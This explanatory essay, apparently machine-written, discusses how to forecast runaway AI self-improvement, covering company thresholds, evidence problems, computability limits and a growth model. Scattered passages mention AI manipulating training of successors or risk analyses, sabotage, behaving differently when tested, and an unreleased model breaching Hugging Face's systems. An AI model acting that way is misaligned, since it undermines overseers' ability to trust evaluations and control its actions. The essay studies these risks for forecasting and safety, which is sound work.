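# How to tell whether AI is close to runaway self-improvement

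## What is being forecast, and the thresholds companies have set

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. One possible outcome is an intelligence explosion, in which AI capability grows faster and faster over a short time. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the case for such an outcome in 1965, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He reasoned that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could do the same. The first such machine, he wrote, would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

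Good's argument starts with a machine that already outdoes everyone. The AI systems of 2026 fit that argument less neatly. They do much of the work of building their successors, mostly under human supervision, at a few companies that have specified in advance how much self-improvement should change the companies' behaviour. A forecast of how close AI is to runaway self-improvement therefore depends on whether it is about AI doing this work, the runaway loop itself, or a threshold in a company's policy.

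### How a frontier model is made, and where AI takes part

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems of its day. Developing one starts when a researcher suspects that a different network design, mix of training text or way of grading answers would give a better model. Engineers turn the idea into code and test it, often by training one small model with the change and another without it. Many ideas fail at this stage, and some that work on small models fail on large ones. The ideas that survive go into a full training run, which can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months.

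Pre-training, the first part of that run, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often many billions, that determine its behaviour) until the model predicts a huge body of text well. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this is how the company's models learn to reason at length before they answer, try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Experiments and full training runs share the same computing power, and a company never has enough for every idea its staff want to try.

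AI now takes part in most of these steps. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that models help OpenAI's researchers with experiments, algorithms and code. Models also produce training material for one another. For example, OpenAI used an automated attacker to teach Astra to resist malicious instructions. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while people supervise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" the same month, for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

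The 26% is a share of the work. It doesn't show whether the work is going faster, because the tasks that Claude leads may not have been the ones slowing it down.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI is "building itself" may be making any of four claims:

- AI assists research.
- AI speeds up overall progress.
- The loop is self-sustaining, meaning that each gain in AI's research ability produces more further progress than the growing difficulty of research takes away.
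- The result is dangerous, because it outruns security, testing and oversight.

Faster AI progress is easy to confuse with runaway self-improvement. In November 2026, Marketplace reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models had improved on certain tasks about twice as fast in 2026 as in previous years. The next paragraph of the report was about recursive self-improvement, "where AI sort of builds itself leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities". METR's estimate is evidence of a speed-up, but it would take much more evidence to show an explosion.

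AI can assist research heavily without speeding up progress much. If writing code takes 40% of a project's time and running experiments takes the other 60%, an AI that makes coding ten times faster cuts the project to 64% of its original length. The work goes only about 1.6 times as fast, even though AI now does nearly all of the coding. Experiments have become the bottleneck, an input that limits progress however much the other inputs grow. If the company's chips were already in use day and night, the gain may be even smaller, because researchers just join the queue for them sooner.

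Anthropic had trouble with a subtler version of this case, in which AI tools make progress far faster than it would be without them, but other sources of progress dry up, so the overall pace is no faster than before. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, excludes this case from its threshold. The company's reason is that the two effects may keep offsetting each other, which would be a reason to expect the trend to continue rather than steepen.

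Progress can also speed up without becoming self-sustaining. Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress this year. The next models are better researchers, but the easy improvements are gone, and each new one takes more ideas and experiments than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the models' ability, the pace levels off or falls back. Progress keeps accelerating only if ability grows faster. A single year of doubled progress looks the same in both cases, which is much of the reason forecasting is hard.

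A self-sustaining loop also doesn't have to be dangerous. It might be slow. Growth that sped up by a percent or two a year would meet the definition and leave decades to adapt. The loop might also speed up safety work. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could work on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) as well as on capabilities. But the company also said, according to the Los Angeles Times, that it cannot assume safety will keep pace.

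The danger is that capabilities could advance faster than safeguards, and the companies worry about different ways this might happen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that new capabilities and risks, including risks to human control of the AI system itself, could arrive faster than the company's present oversight can identify them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts more weight on theft, because someone who obtained a model that could automate AI research, and who had enough computing power, might reach far greater capabilities in a short time. Anthropic worries about the reliability of the evidence, since AI systems might by then do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate it.

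Some of the danger can arise while AI is only assisting with AI research, before it speeds that research up or improves itself in a loop. Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. In the near term, Anthropic expects this threshold to apply mainly to AI used inside AI companies, where a system might manipulate the training of its successors.

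### The lines the companies have drawn

A threshold is a level of capability or acceleration at which a company or government has said it will act. Some of the three companies' tests concern what AI could do in place of people, and others concern how fast AI is progressing.

| Company and level | Condition | What is supposed to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated R&D, by substitution | Models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost | Stronger security, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, published risk reports with outside review |
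| Anthropic: automated R&D, by acceleration | AI capabilities advance at twice the rate seen without significant AI help, or Anthropic expects them to, plausibly because of research automation | The same |
| OpenAI: High | The model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Security controls at the company's High standard |
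| OpenAI: Critical | Either a superhuman research-scientist agent exists, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google: acceleration level 1 | Use of the AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rates | Security level 3 |
| Google: automation level 1 | The AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Security level 4, which Google says the whole field must adopt |

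The security levels come from a scale by the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against theft. Higher levels are meant to protect against more capable attackers.

#### Anthropic: two years of progress in one

Anthropic's substitution test is hypothetical. Nobody can directly observe whether models could replace the entire research staff unless the company tries to run without those people, so an assessor has to infer the answer from testing the models and watching which jobs still need a person.

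The acceleration test requires Anthropic to observe or expect a doubling in the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities. The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that research automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued. This last condition makes the self-sustaining loop part of the threshold, but only as a judgement about what is likely.

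Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two such years multiply to 81-fold, so doubling the rate requires an 81-fold scaleup in a single year, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input to research does not necessarily give twice the progress. A company whose staff get through twice as much work could still be well short of the threshold.

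Applying the test requires a measure of capability that stays meaningful across several generations of models, a baseline from before AI did much of the research, and an argument about cause. The causal attribution only has to be plausible. Expectation is enough, so Anthropic can cross the threshold on the basis of a forecast. In a securities filing of November 2026, it said it had done so.

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold repeatedly. It added one for AI research in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, the automation of entry-level research and a dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. But in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling the level out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A new version that month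 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean progress in capabilities or in researchers' productivity, and in April the company specified capabilities. In the July revision, it admitted that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and "has proven difficult to operationalize". The changes address real ambiguities that anyone else writing such a rule would face, although they can also be read as the company moving its own goalposts.

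Crossing this threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company recommends that all developers who reach it provide, among other things, a strong argument that even insiders with the fullest access could not use the models to do catastrophic harm, but it says it cannot commit to following its recommendations on its own. It does commit to delaying development where necessary in some circumstances, such as when it has a model past this threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

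#### OpenAI: a generation in a fifth of the time

OpenAI's High level is based on uplift, meaning how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. To tell whether a model has reached this level, one would have to compare what OpenAI's researchers achieve with it to what they achieved in 2024, and judge whether the difference is as large as the help of a good human engineer. OpenAI treats the level as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate, and as the point by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security that the Critical level will need.

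At the Critical level, OpenAI's leading indicator is a superhuman research scientist, which should appear before progress itself speeds up. The table of thresholds does not define the term. The lagging indicator is the speed-up itself, measured by the time between model generations. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 rate. Checking this indicator would mean timing each new model, judging whether it was as large a step as that from o1 to o3, and seeing whether the pace held for several months.

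*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on an online forum, argues that the lagging indicator would come too late. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the condition was met (seven months at five times the old pace amount to 35 months). It contrasts OpenAI's condition with Anthropic's twofold test. It also objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an external evaluator in the documentation for the model GPT-5.5. It proposes halting when METR's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that a model completes half the time, passes two months, as measured by an independent body.

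The objection about timing seems right about the lagging indicator. The leading indicator could in principle come first, but without a definition it is hard to say who would notice it. The proposed remedy would be more precise than the current measure but would no longer measure what matters, because a model might manage two-month tasks while chips, or the choice of what to study, still held research back.

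OpenAI's experience with cybersecurity suggests that "halt" means not going ahead until certain conditions are met. The framework also calls for a halt at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, yet in September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level. OpenAI says it first tightened isolation, encrypted saved copies of the model and extended its monitoring. OpenAI itself judges when it has met the conditions. The framework may also change. OpenAI was already rewriting it in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

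#### Google: acceleration without a number

Google DeepMind uses what it calls critical capability levels, at which a model without further safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its acceleration level has no numerical threshold. An assessor would have to show that AI progress had become substantially faster and that use of the AI had caused this, and two careful people could look at the same data and disagree about whether the change was substantial. The level also applies only after the acceleration has happened. However, Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels to flag models that may reach them before the next full assessment.

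The automation level resembles Anthropic's substitution test, with a tighter limit on cost. The phrase "any team" is somewhat ambiguous. It most naturally means every team that works on improving AI capabilities, but it could also mean at least one, which would be a much lower threshold.

Google is more explicit than the others about where the evidence should come from. With misuse, attackers might try harder than a company's own testers to draw out everything a model can do, which is called elicitation. With AI research, Google does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into elicitation than it does itself. It may therefore judge these levels by its own progress at accelerating research, in addition to formal tests. This argument is sensible, but it leaves some of the best evidence about the threshold inside the company that the threshold is supposed to constrain.

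### Why "close" has several answers

Companies and critics disagree about what recursive self-improvement is. The Los Angeles Times reports that some use the term for any use of AI to help improve models, while others reserve it for AI that works on improving models with full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, takes the broader view and points out that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, is thinking of an AI that designs its successor, which designs the next, and so on. He thinks the companies are getting closer to this and that it is a terrible idea.

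The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can shift even within one company. OpenAI's framework equates it with fully automated AI research and development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects the current pace of progress to lead to recursive self-improvement, which Kumari describes as AI systems increasingly helping to improve the systems that follow them. That is a far weaker condition. OpenAI has also stated that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today", in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. These statements are consistent only if readers distinguish fully automated or autonomous improvement from improvement that AI helps with.

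Dates need the same care. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but meeting that goal would not show that progress had become self-sustaining. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each model at xAI, which makes Grok, is built by the one before it with people "gradually getting less and less in the loop", and that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027. He was predicting when people would be out of the process, which leaves open how fast it would then run. A fully automated laboratory might be no faster than the one it replaced if its chips limited how fast it could work.

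## Why no single observation can settle the question

Seeing a fully automated AI laboratory would not be enough to tell whether its progress had become self-sustaining. Neither would a record test score, a year of doubled progress or a warning from a chief executive. Each of these is more likely if self-sustaining progress is near, but each could also occur if it is far off or never happens.

### No earlier cases to count

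Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often an event has happened in similar cases. A seismologist can count how many small tremors were followed by a large earthquake and how many were not. Nobody can do this for recursive self-improvement, because no laboratory has ever handed all its research over to AI and then either sped up or stalled. So no one knows what such a laboratory looks like two years beforehand.

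In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) imagined watching a thousand Earths go through the same history. An observer might find that a computer's victory at the board game Go reliably comes ten years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. We have only one Earth, so anyone can argue that Go was just easier than it looked.

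Forecasters can draw on cases from outside AI, but their conclusions then depend mostly on which cases they choose. Some observers liken the use of AI in AI research to spreadsheets replacing paper, according to Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) in *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Many such tools have sped up work without setting off a runaway. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, preferred a comparison with the arrival of human beings, a one-time event that produced a species able to solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. These two comparisons make a runaway look almost impossible and almost natural, respectively, before anyone has examined an AI system.

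The history of technology also offers examples of failed forecasts. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky uses these cases to argue that even the people closest to a breakthrough often can't see it coming, but he concedes that other people correctly predicted that a breakthrough was decades away. Other forecasts have been too early, such as I. J. Good's view that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. People tend to remember the striking cases, so calculating an error rate would require collecting the forgotten forecasts too.

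### The loop runs through a whole laboratory

Most tests of AI examine a model, but a model does not improve by itself. Its developers use it, along with staff, chips and data, to make another model. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, and the most sensible answer for now is the laboratory that develops the models.

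Suppose two companies have the same model, but only one has spare chips and a reliable way to tell good ideas from bad ones. The model might set off a self-sustaining loop of improvement at that company and only lengthen the queue for chips at the other. No test of the model alone could reveal this difference.

Toner and colleagues suggest watching the laboratory itself. One could measure how computing power is split between experiments designed mostly by AI and those designed by people, or estimate the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. One could also see whether a company lays off junior engineers while hiring research scientists, or keeps its best model to itself for longer. These signs are more direct, but each has other possible explanations. A company might lay people off because it is short of money, or hold a model back because it is worried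 about misuse. Staffing changes could also come late, because a company might stop relying on its researchers well before it stopped employing them.

### Secret evidence and late evidence

Nearly all the information about automation inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. Toner and colleagues describe these releases as patchy and voluntary, and warn that an enormous acceleration could take place in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began operating outside the company. Outsiders given access may still be unable to show what they found. When METR assessed Anthropic's rate of progress, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR considered most useful. Companies may also want to exaggerate their rate of progress when they are about to sell shares, or hide it when they are worried about competitors or regulators.

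Yudkowsky argues that the timing of a breakthrough depends on the best-informed team, while almost everyone who forecasts it has only average knowledge. When Fermi built his reactor in a squash court at the University of Chicago, nuclear energy probably still felt decades away to physicists outside the project.

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, writing in a personal capacity, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). They urged governments to find out how far AI companies, including some of the researchers' own employers, had automated their research, and to prepare ways of slowing it. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes a matter of weeks (Olson,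 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). At that pace, a government that waited for proof might get it too late to respond.

Evidence that AI can fully automate AI research is likely to come late. Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then running experiments, then coming up with ideas, and finally setting the direction of whole research programmes. Full automation requires all four, and there may be little evidence of AI setting research direction until shortly before full automation arrives. As a partial remedy, they propose timing how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. That would help if the rungs were about equally far apart, but nobody knows whether they are.

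### Three curves that start alike

A small calculation shows how much clarity one gives up by looking early. Let *y* be some measure of AI capability that starts at 1 and at first grows by 0.1 per unit of time. It might continue in any of these ways:

- **Runaway:** *y* = 10/(10 − *t*). The percentage growth rate rises in step with *y* itself, so each gain speeds up the next.
- **Exponential:** *y* = e^(0.1*t*). The growth rate stays at 10% however high *y* gets.
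- **Levelling off:** *y* = 5/(1 + 4e^(−*t*/8)). Growth slows as *y* approaches a ceiling of 5.

All three have the same level and the same slope at the start.

| Time | Runaway | Exponential | Levelling off | Runaway above exponential by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 2% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 6% |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 12% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.59 | 21% |
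| 8 | 5.00 | 2.23 | 2.02 | 125% |
| 9 | 10.00 | 2.46 | 2.18 | 307% |

The runaway curve becomes infinite at *t* = 10. No real quantity can do that, so some limit would take over first, but the formula describes the growth before then well enough. If measurements are accurate only to within 10%, an observer can't tell the runaway curve from the exponential until almost *t* = 4, when about 40% of the time is gone. That leaves about six years to act if the unit is a year, or six months if it is a month. Telling steady growth from growth that is about to level off takes even longer, because the levelling-off curve stays within 10% of the exponential until after *t* = 8.

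The example also assumes that the observer knows the starting level and growth rate exactly. Real forecasters have to estimate both from the same noisy data. An exponential that starts slightly lower and grows faster, 0.91e^(0.175*t*), stays within about 10% of the runaway curve until *t* = 7. More measurements help if their errors are independent, because the errors then average out. They help much less if the errors are all in the same direction, which could happen if every benchmark tested the skills that companies train their models for.

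### How each side explains the other's evidence

Philosophers of science use the term "underdetermination" for cases where the evidence fits more than one theory. *Underdetermination at the frontier*, by the blogger elsiejang1, applies the idea to self-improvement, drawing on the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They held that nobody can test a hypothesis by itself, because every prediction also relies on background assumptions. When a prediction fails, one can blame an assumption and keep the hypothesis.

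When an observation contradicts a theory, it is sometimes right to keep the theory and change another assumption. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and astronomers found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, so Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that the error was in Newton's theory. Le Verrier used the same reasoning in both cases, and no one could have known in advance which proposal would succeed.

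Toner and colleagues found the same pattern at their workshop. People who expected slow progress pointed out that the best models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected fast progress blamed the software around the models, which developers could soon fix. When they pointed to the growing share of research tasks that AI could do, the other side replied that these tasks were the ones that were easy to specify and grade, so AI was only reaching the next obstacle sooner.

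A rising share of automated work is compatible with at least four futures that the workshop considered:

- The gains compound, and any remaining obstacles soon fall.
- The gains compound for a while, but capabilities level off because research yields too little in return.
- Some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest.
- Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The share of Anthropic's research that Claude now leads is evidence against the view that AI would never do such work, but it helps much less in distinguishing between these four possibilities.

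However, underdetermination is a weaker obstacle than it may seem, because it applies to any single observation, and a set of observations can be harder to explain away. Le Verrier's excuse for Uranus could itself be tested, because it predicted where in the sky astronomers would find a new planet. Excuses about AI can be tested in the same way. Anyone who blames a model's failure on poor software should be willing to predict that better software will fix it, and roughly when. Someone who protects a theory with one excuse after another, none of which is ever confirmed, is in the same position as the astronomers who proposed Vulcan, a planet that was never found.

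### What computability theory rules out

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues for a more fundamental limit, that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will harm people. Suppose a checker could always give the right answer for any program and its input. For any program T, we can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so the checker could determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

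Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result from harm to almost any behaviour. It shows that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it and others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues count displaying superintelligence as such a property, and conclude that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived."

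That conclusion goes further than Rice's theorem, which rules out a single method that works for all programs but doesn't show that any particular program is beyond analysis. The paper's own example is the busy beaver, a tiny program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2016 researchers still couldn't analyze about 40 of the programs with five internal states. In 2024, however, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

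Engineers can also choose programs that are easier to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but doubt it could work for a superintelligence. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI model and propose building systems whose design guarantees the desired properties, including that they always halt.

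Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that such guarantees don't survive self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita treats self-modification as a rule that turns one program into the next, and uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would need auditing too. But Gumbau Mezquita grants that one can check a single fixed system at a single moment. A company can therefore test each new model before using it, which is still valuable even though it doesn't guarantee that all future models will be safe.

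The theorems matter less for forecasting than for safety. Whether progress is speeding up depends on chips, staff and the difficulty of the remaining problems, as well as on what a program computes. Forecasters can often put limits on the pace of progress without analysing the program. If each full training run occupies all of a company's chips for a month, the company can't complete more than twelve a year, however clever its AI is. Testing can also provide statistical evidence. If a system makes no serious mistake in 300 trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate of such mistakes is below about 1%, provided the trials are a fair sample of its work. That condition is hard to meet, particularly if the system can tell when someone is testing it.

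### Predicting something smarter than oneself

Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The essay *Vingean uncertainty* develops the point with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making those moves. So people who build a machine that plays better than they do cannot predict exactly what it will play. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this to domains too complicated for perfect play, which excludes games like noughts and crosses. It also applies the principle to AI that builds AI, where whoever approves a successor's design cannot know exactly what the successor will do.

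You can still predict who will win. Suppose you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and a second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You would make the same forecast for both machines on every turn, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue probably reflects something you missed.

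By the same reasoning, a forecaster can't list the discoveries a superhuman AI researcher would make without making them first. But the forecaster can try to predict how much computing power the research will use, or how quickly the researcher's models will improve. These predictions are harder than the chess one. Deep Blue's victory was predictable because its human opponent's strength was known, whereas an AI researcher's progress depends on the remaining difficulty of AI research, which might grow faster than its ability. Vinge's principle is a good reason to measure outcomes instead of guessing the steps that lead to them, but it doesn't make an intelligence explosion more likely.

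### The fire alarm, nine years later

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. In other versions of the experiment, students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% did so when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky argues that people were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

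Yudkowsky claimed that there will be no fire alarm for AGI. There may be signs before it arrives, but people will always be able to dispute them, and there will be "no unmistakable sign before then that everyone knows and agrees on." One reason is that AI's first impressive feats tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When Deep Blue won, observers learned as much about chess as about AI. Yudkowsky also predicted that even when researchers lacked only the last piece, the heads of major AI groups would still be writing articles saying it was foolish to worry. His claim was about AGI in general, but the argument also applies to self-improvement.

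The events of 2026 contradict the prediction about the heads of AI groups, unless the last piece is still a long way off. People who say publicly that the danger is near are no longer dismissed as cranks. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk called for a pause or slowdown, as NDTV reported in *How AI Went From Hallucianating To Threatening Humanity*. According to @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (2026), Amodei wrote that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

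The central claim has held up better. The warnings did not produce agreement on how near the danger was or what to do about it. The September paper itself described an intelligence explosion as far from certain, because shortages of computing power, long training runs or diminishing returns might prevent it. President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026). Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) urged readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to let it become cover for entrenching American companies. Anthropic had been calling for restraint, but in November the Future of Life Institute published a statement titled *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*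 (2026). The warning signs are much stronger than in 2017, and people still disagree about them.

People leave a building when the fire alarm rings partly because they have practised since childhood. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay therefore suggested, as a partial remedy, that a society could pick a somewhat arbitrary sign and rehearse its response. The companies' thresholds are an attempt at this, although each company still chooses, interprets and revises its own.

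### Claims that no observation could refute

Sceptics can ask what would count as evidence against a coming intelligence explosion if a bottleneck, a slow year and the absence of visible signs do not. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1934 that a scientific theory must rule something out. We can't use a theory compatible with every outcome to predict which one will happen.

An observation is weak evidence that a self-sustaining loop is near if it would be almost as likely without one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a loop is near, and then sees a sign that would be 90% likely if it were near and 80% likely if it weren't. The probability should rise only to about 11%. If the sign would be just 30% likely without a nearby loop, the probability should rise to 25%. For the same reason, people who stretch their theory to fit any outcome get almost no support for it from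 what they observe.

But the objection applies equally to those who expect a plateau, if they dismiss each new ability as one more easy task. It also doesn't apply to every forecast of a runaway, because some can be checked. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added that if it were not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work. And a forecast that is hard to test may still justify precautions. Participants in the 2025 workshop disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion was, but most agreed that it was possible and deserved some preparation.

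A panel of well-known AI researchers once agreed that AGI was far away. To get a more testable answer, Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive achievement they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered examples. One was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other was scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

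It would help if both sides of the present argument said what they expect to happen. Salvaggio contends that AI has improved most at tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that AI agents doing open-ended research still don't notice when an approach has failed and they should start again. A sceptic could predict that this will still be true in two years. Someone who expects runaway self-improvement could name the kind of research project that AI will carry out alone by then, including deciding when to abandon a bad idea.

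## Working out when AI's help with research becomes self-sustaining

Economists had a model of how growing research effort offsets the growing difficulty of research long before AI could do any research. The model gives an exact condition for a self-sustaining loop. Most of the disagreement is about the values of its inputs and what it leaves out.

### From a growth law to a condition

Let *A* stand for the quality of a company's AI software, measured by how much research its models can do on a fixed set of chips. Let *L* stand for research effort, counted in researchers. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a growth law for technology in general, which in this setting reads:

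growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The constant δ only sets the units. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises to compensate.

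With these values, effort has to grow 1.78-fold each time *A* doubles to keep the pace steady. A company that relies on people has to hire more of them to get that increase. If AI does all the research instead, software that is twice as good gives the company twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. This is more than the 1.78-fold increase it needs, so progress speeds up. At λ = 0.4, the company would need 2.38 times the effort, so doubling the number of AI researchers wouldn't be enough to keep the pace steady.

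AI's research effort is *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. If *C* stays fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). This rate rises with *A* when λ is larger than β, that is, when the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. Researchers call this accelerating growth a software intelligence explosion, because better software drives it without new chips.

At λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. The total time is then 1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + …, or about 15 times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took six months, infinitely many would fit into seven and a half years. No real software can do that, but the first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would take less than four years. At λ = 0.4, *r* is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. The first thousandfold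 improvement then takes about seven years, and each later one takes longer. Someone who timed only the first three doublings would have to distinguish the two cases by whether the third took 5.2 months or 6.9 months.

### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing λ and β separately. When software improves at a steady rate, growing research effort must exactly offset growing difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

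Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, made this calculation with recent data. To estimate software progress, Tadepalli relied mainly on how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a graduate-level science test had fallen, and pooled this with three estimates based on training. The pooled estimate was that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing the first by the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

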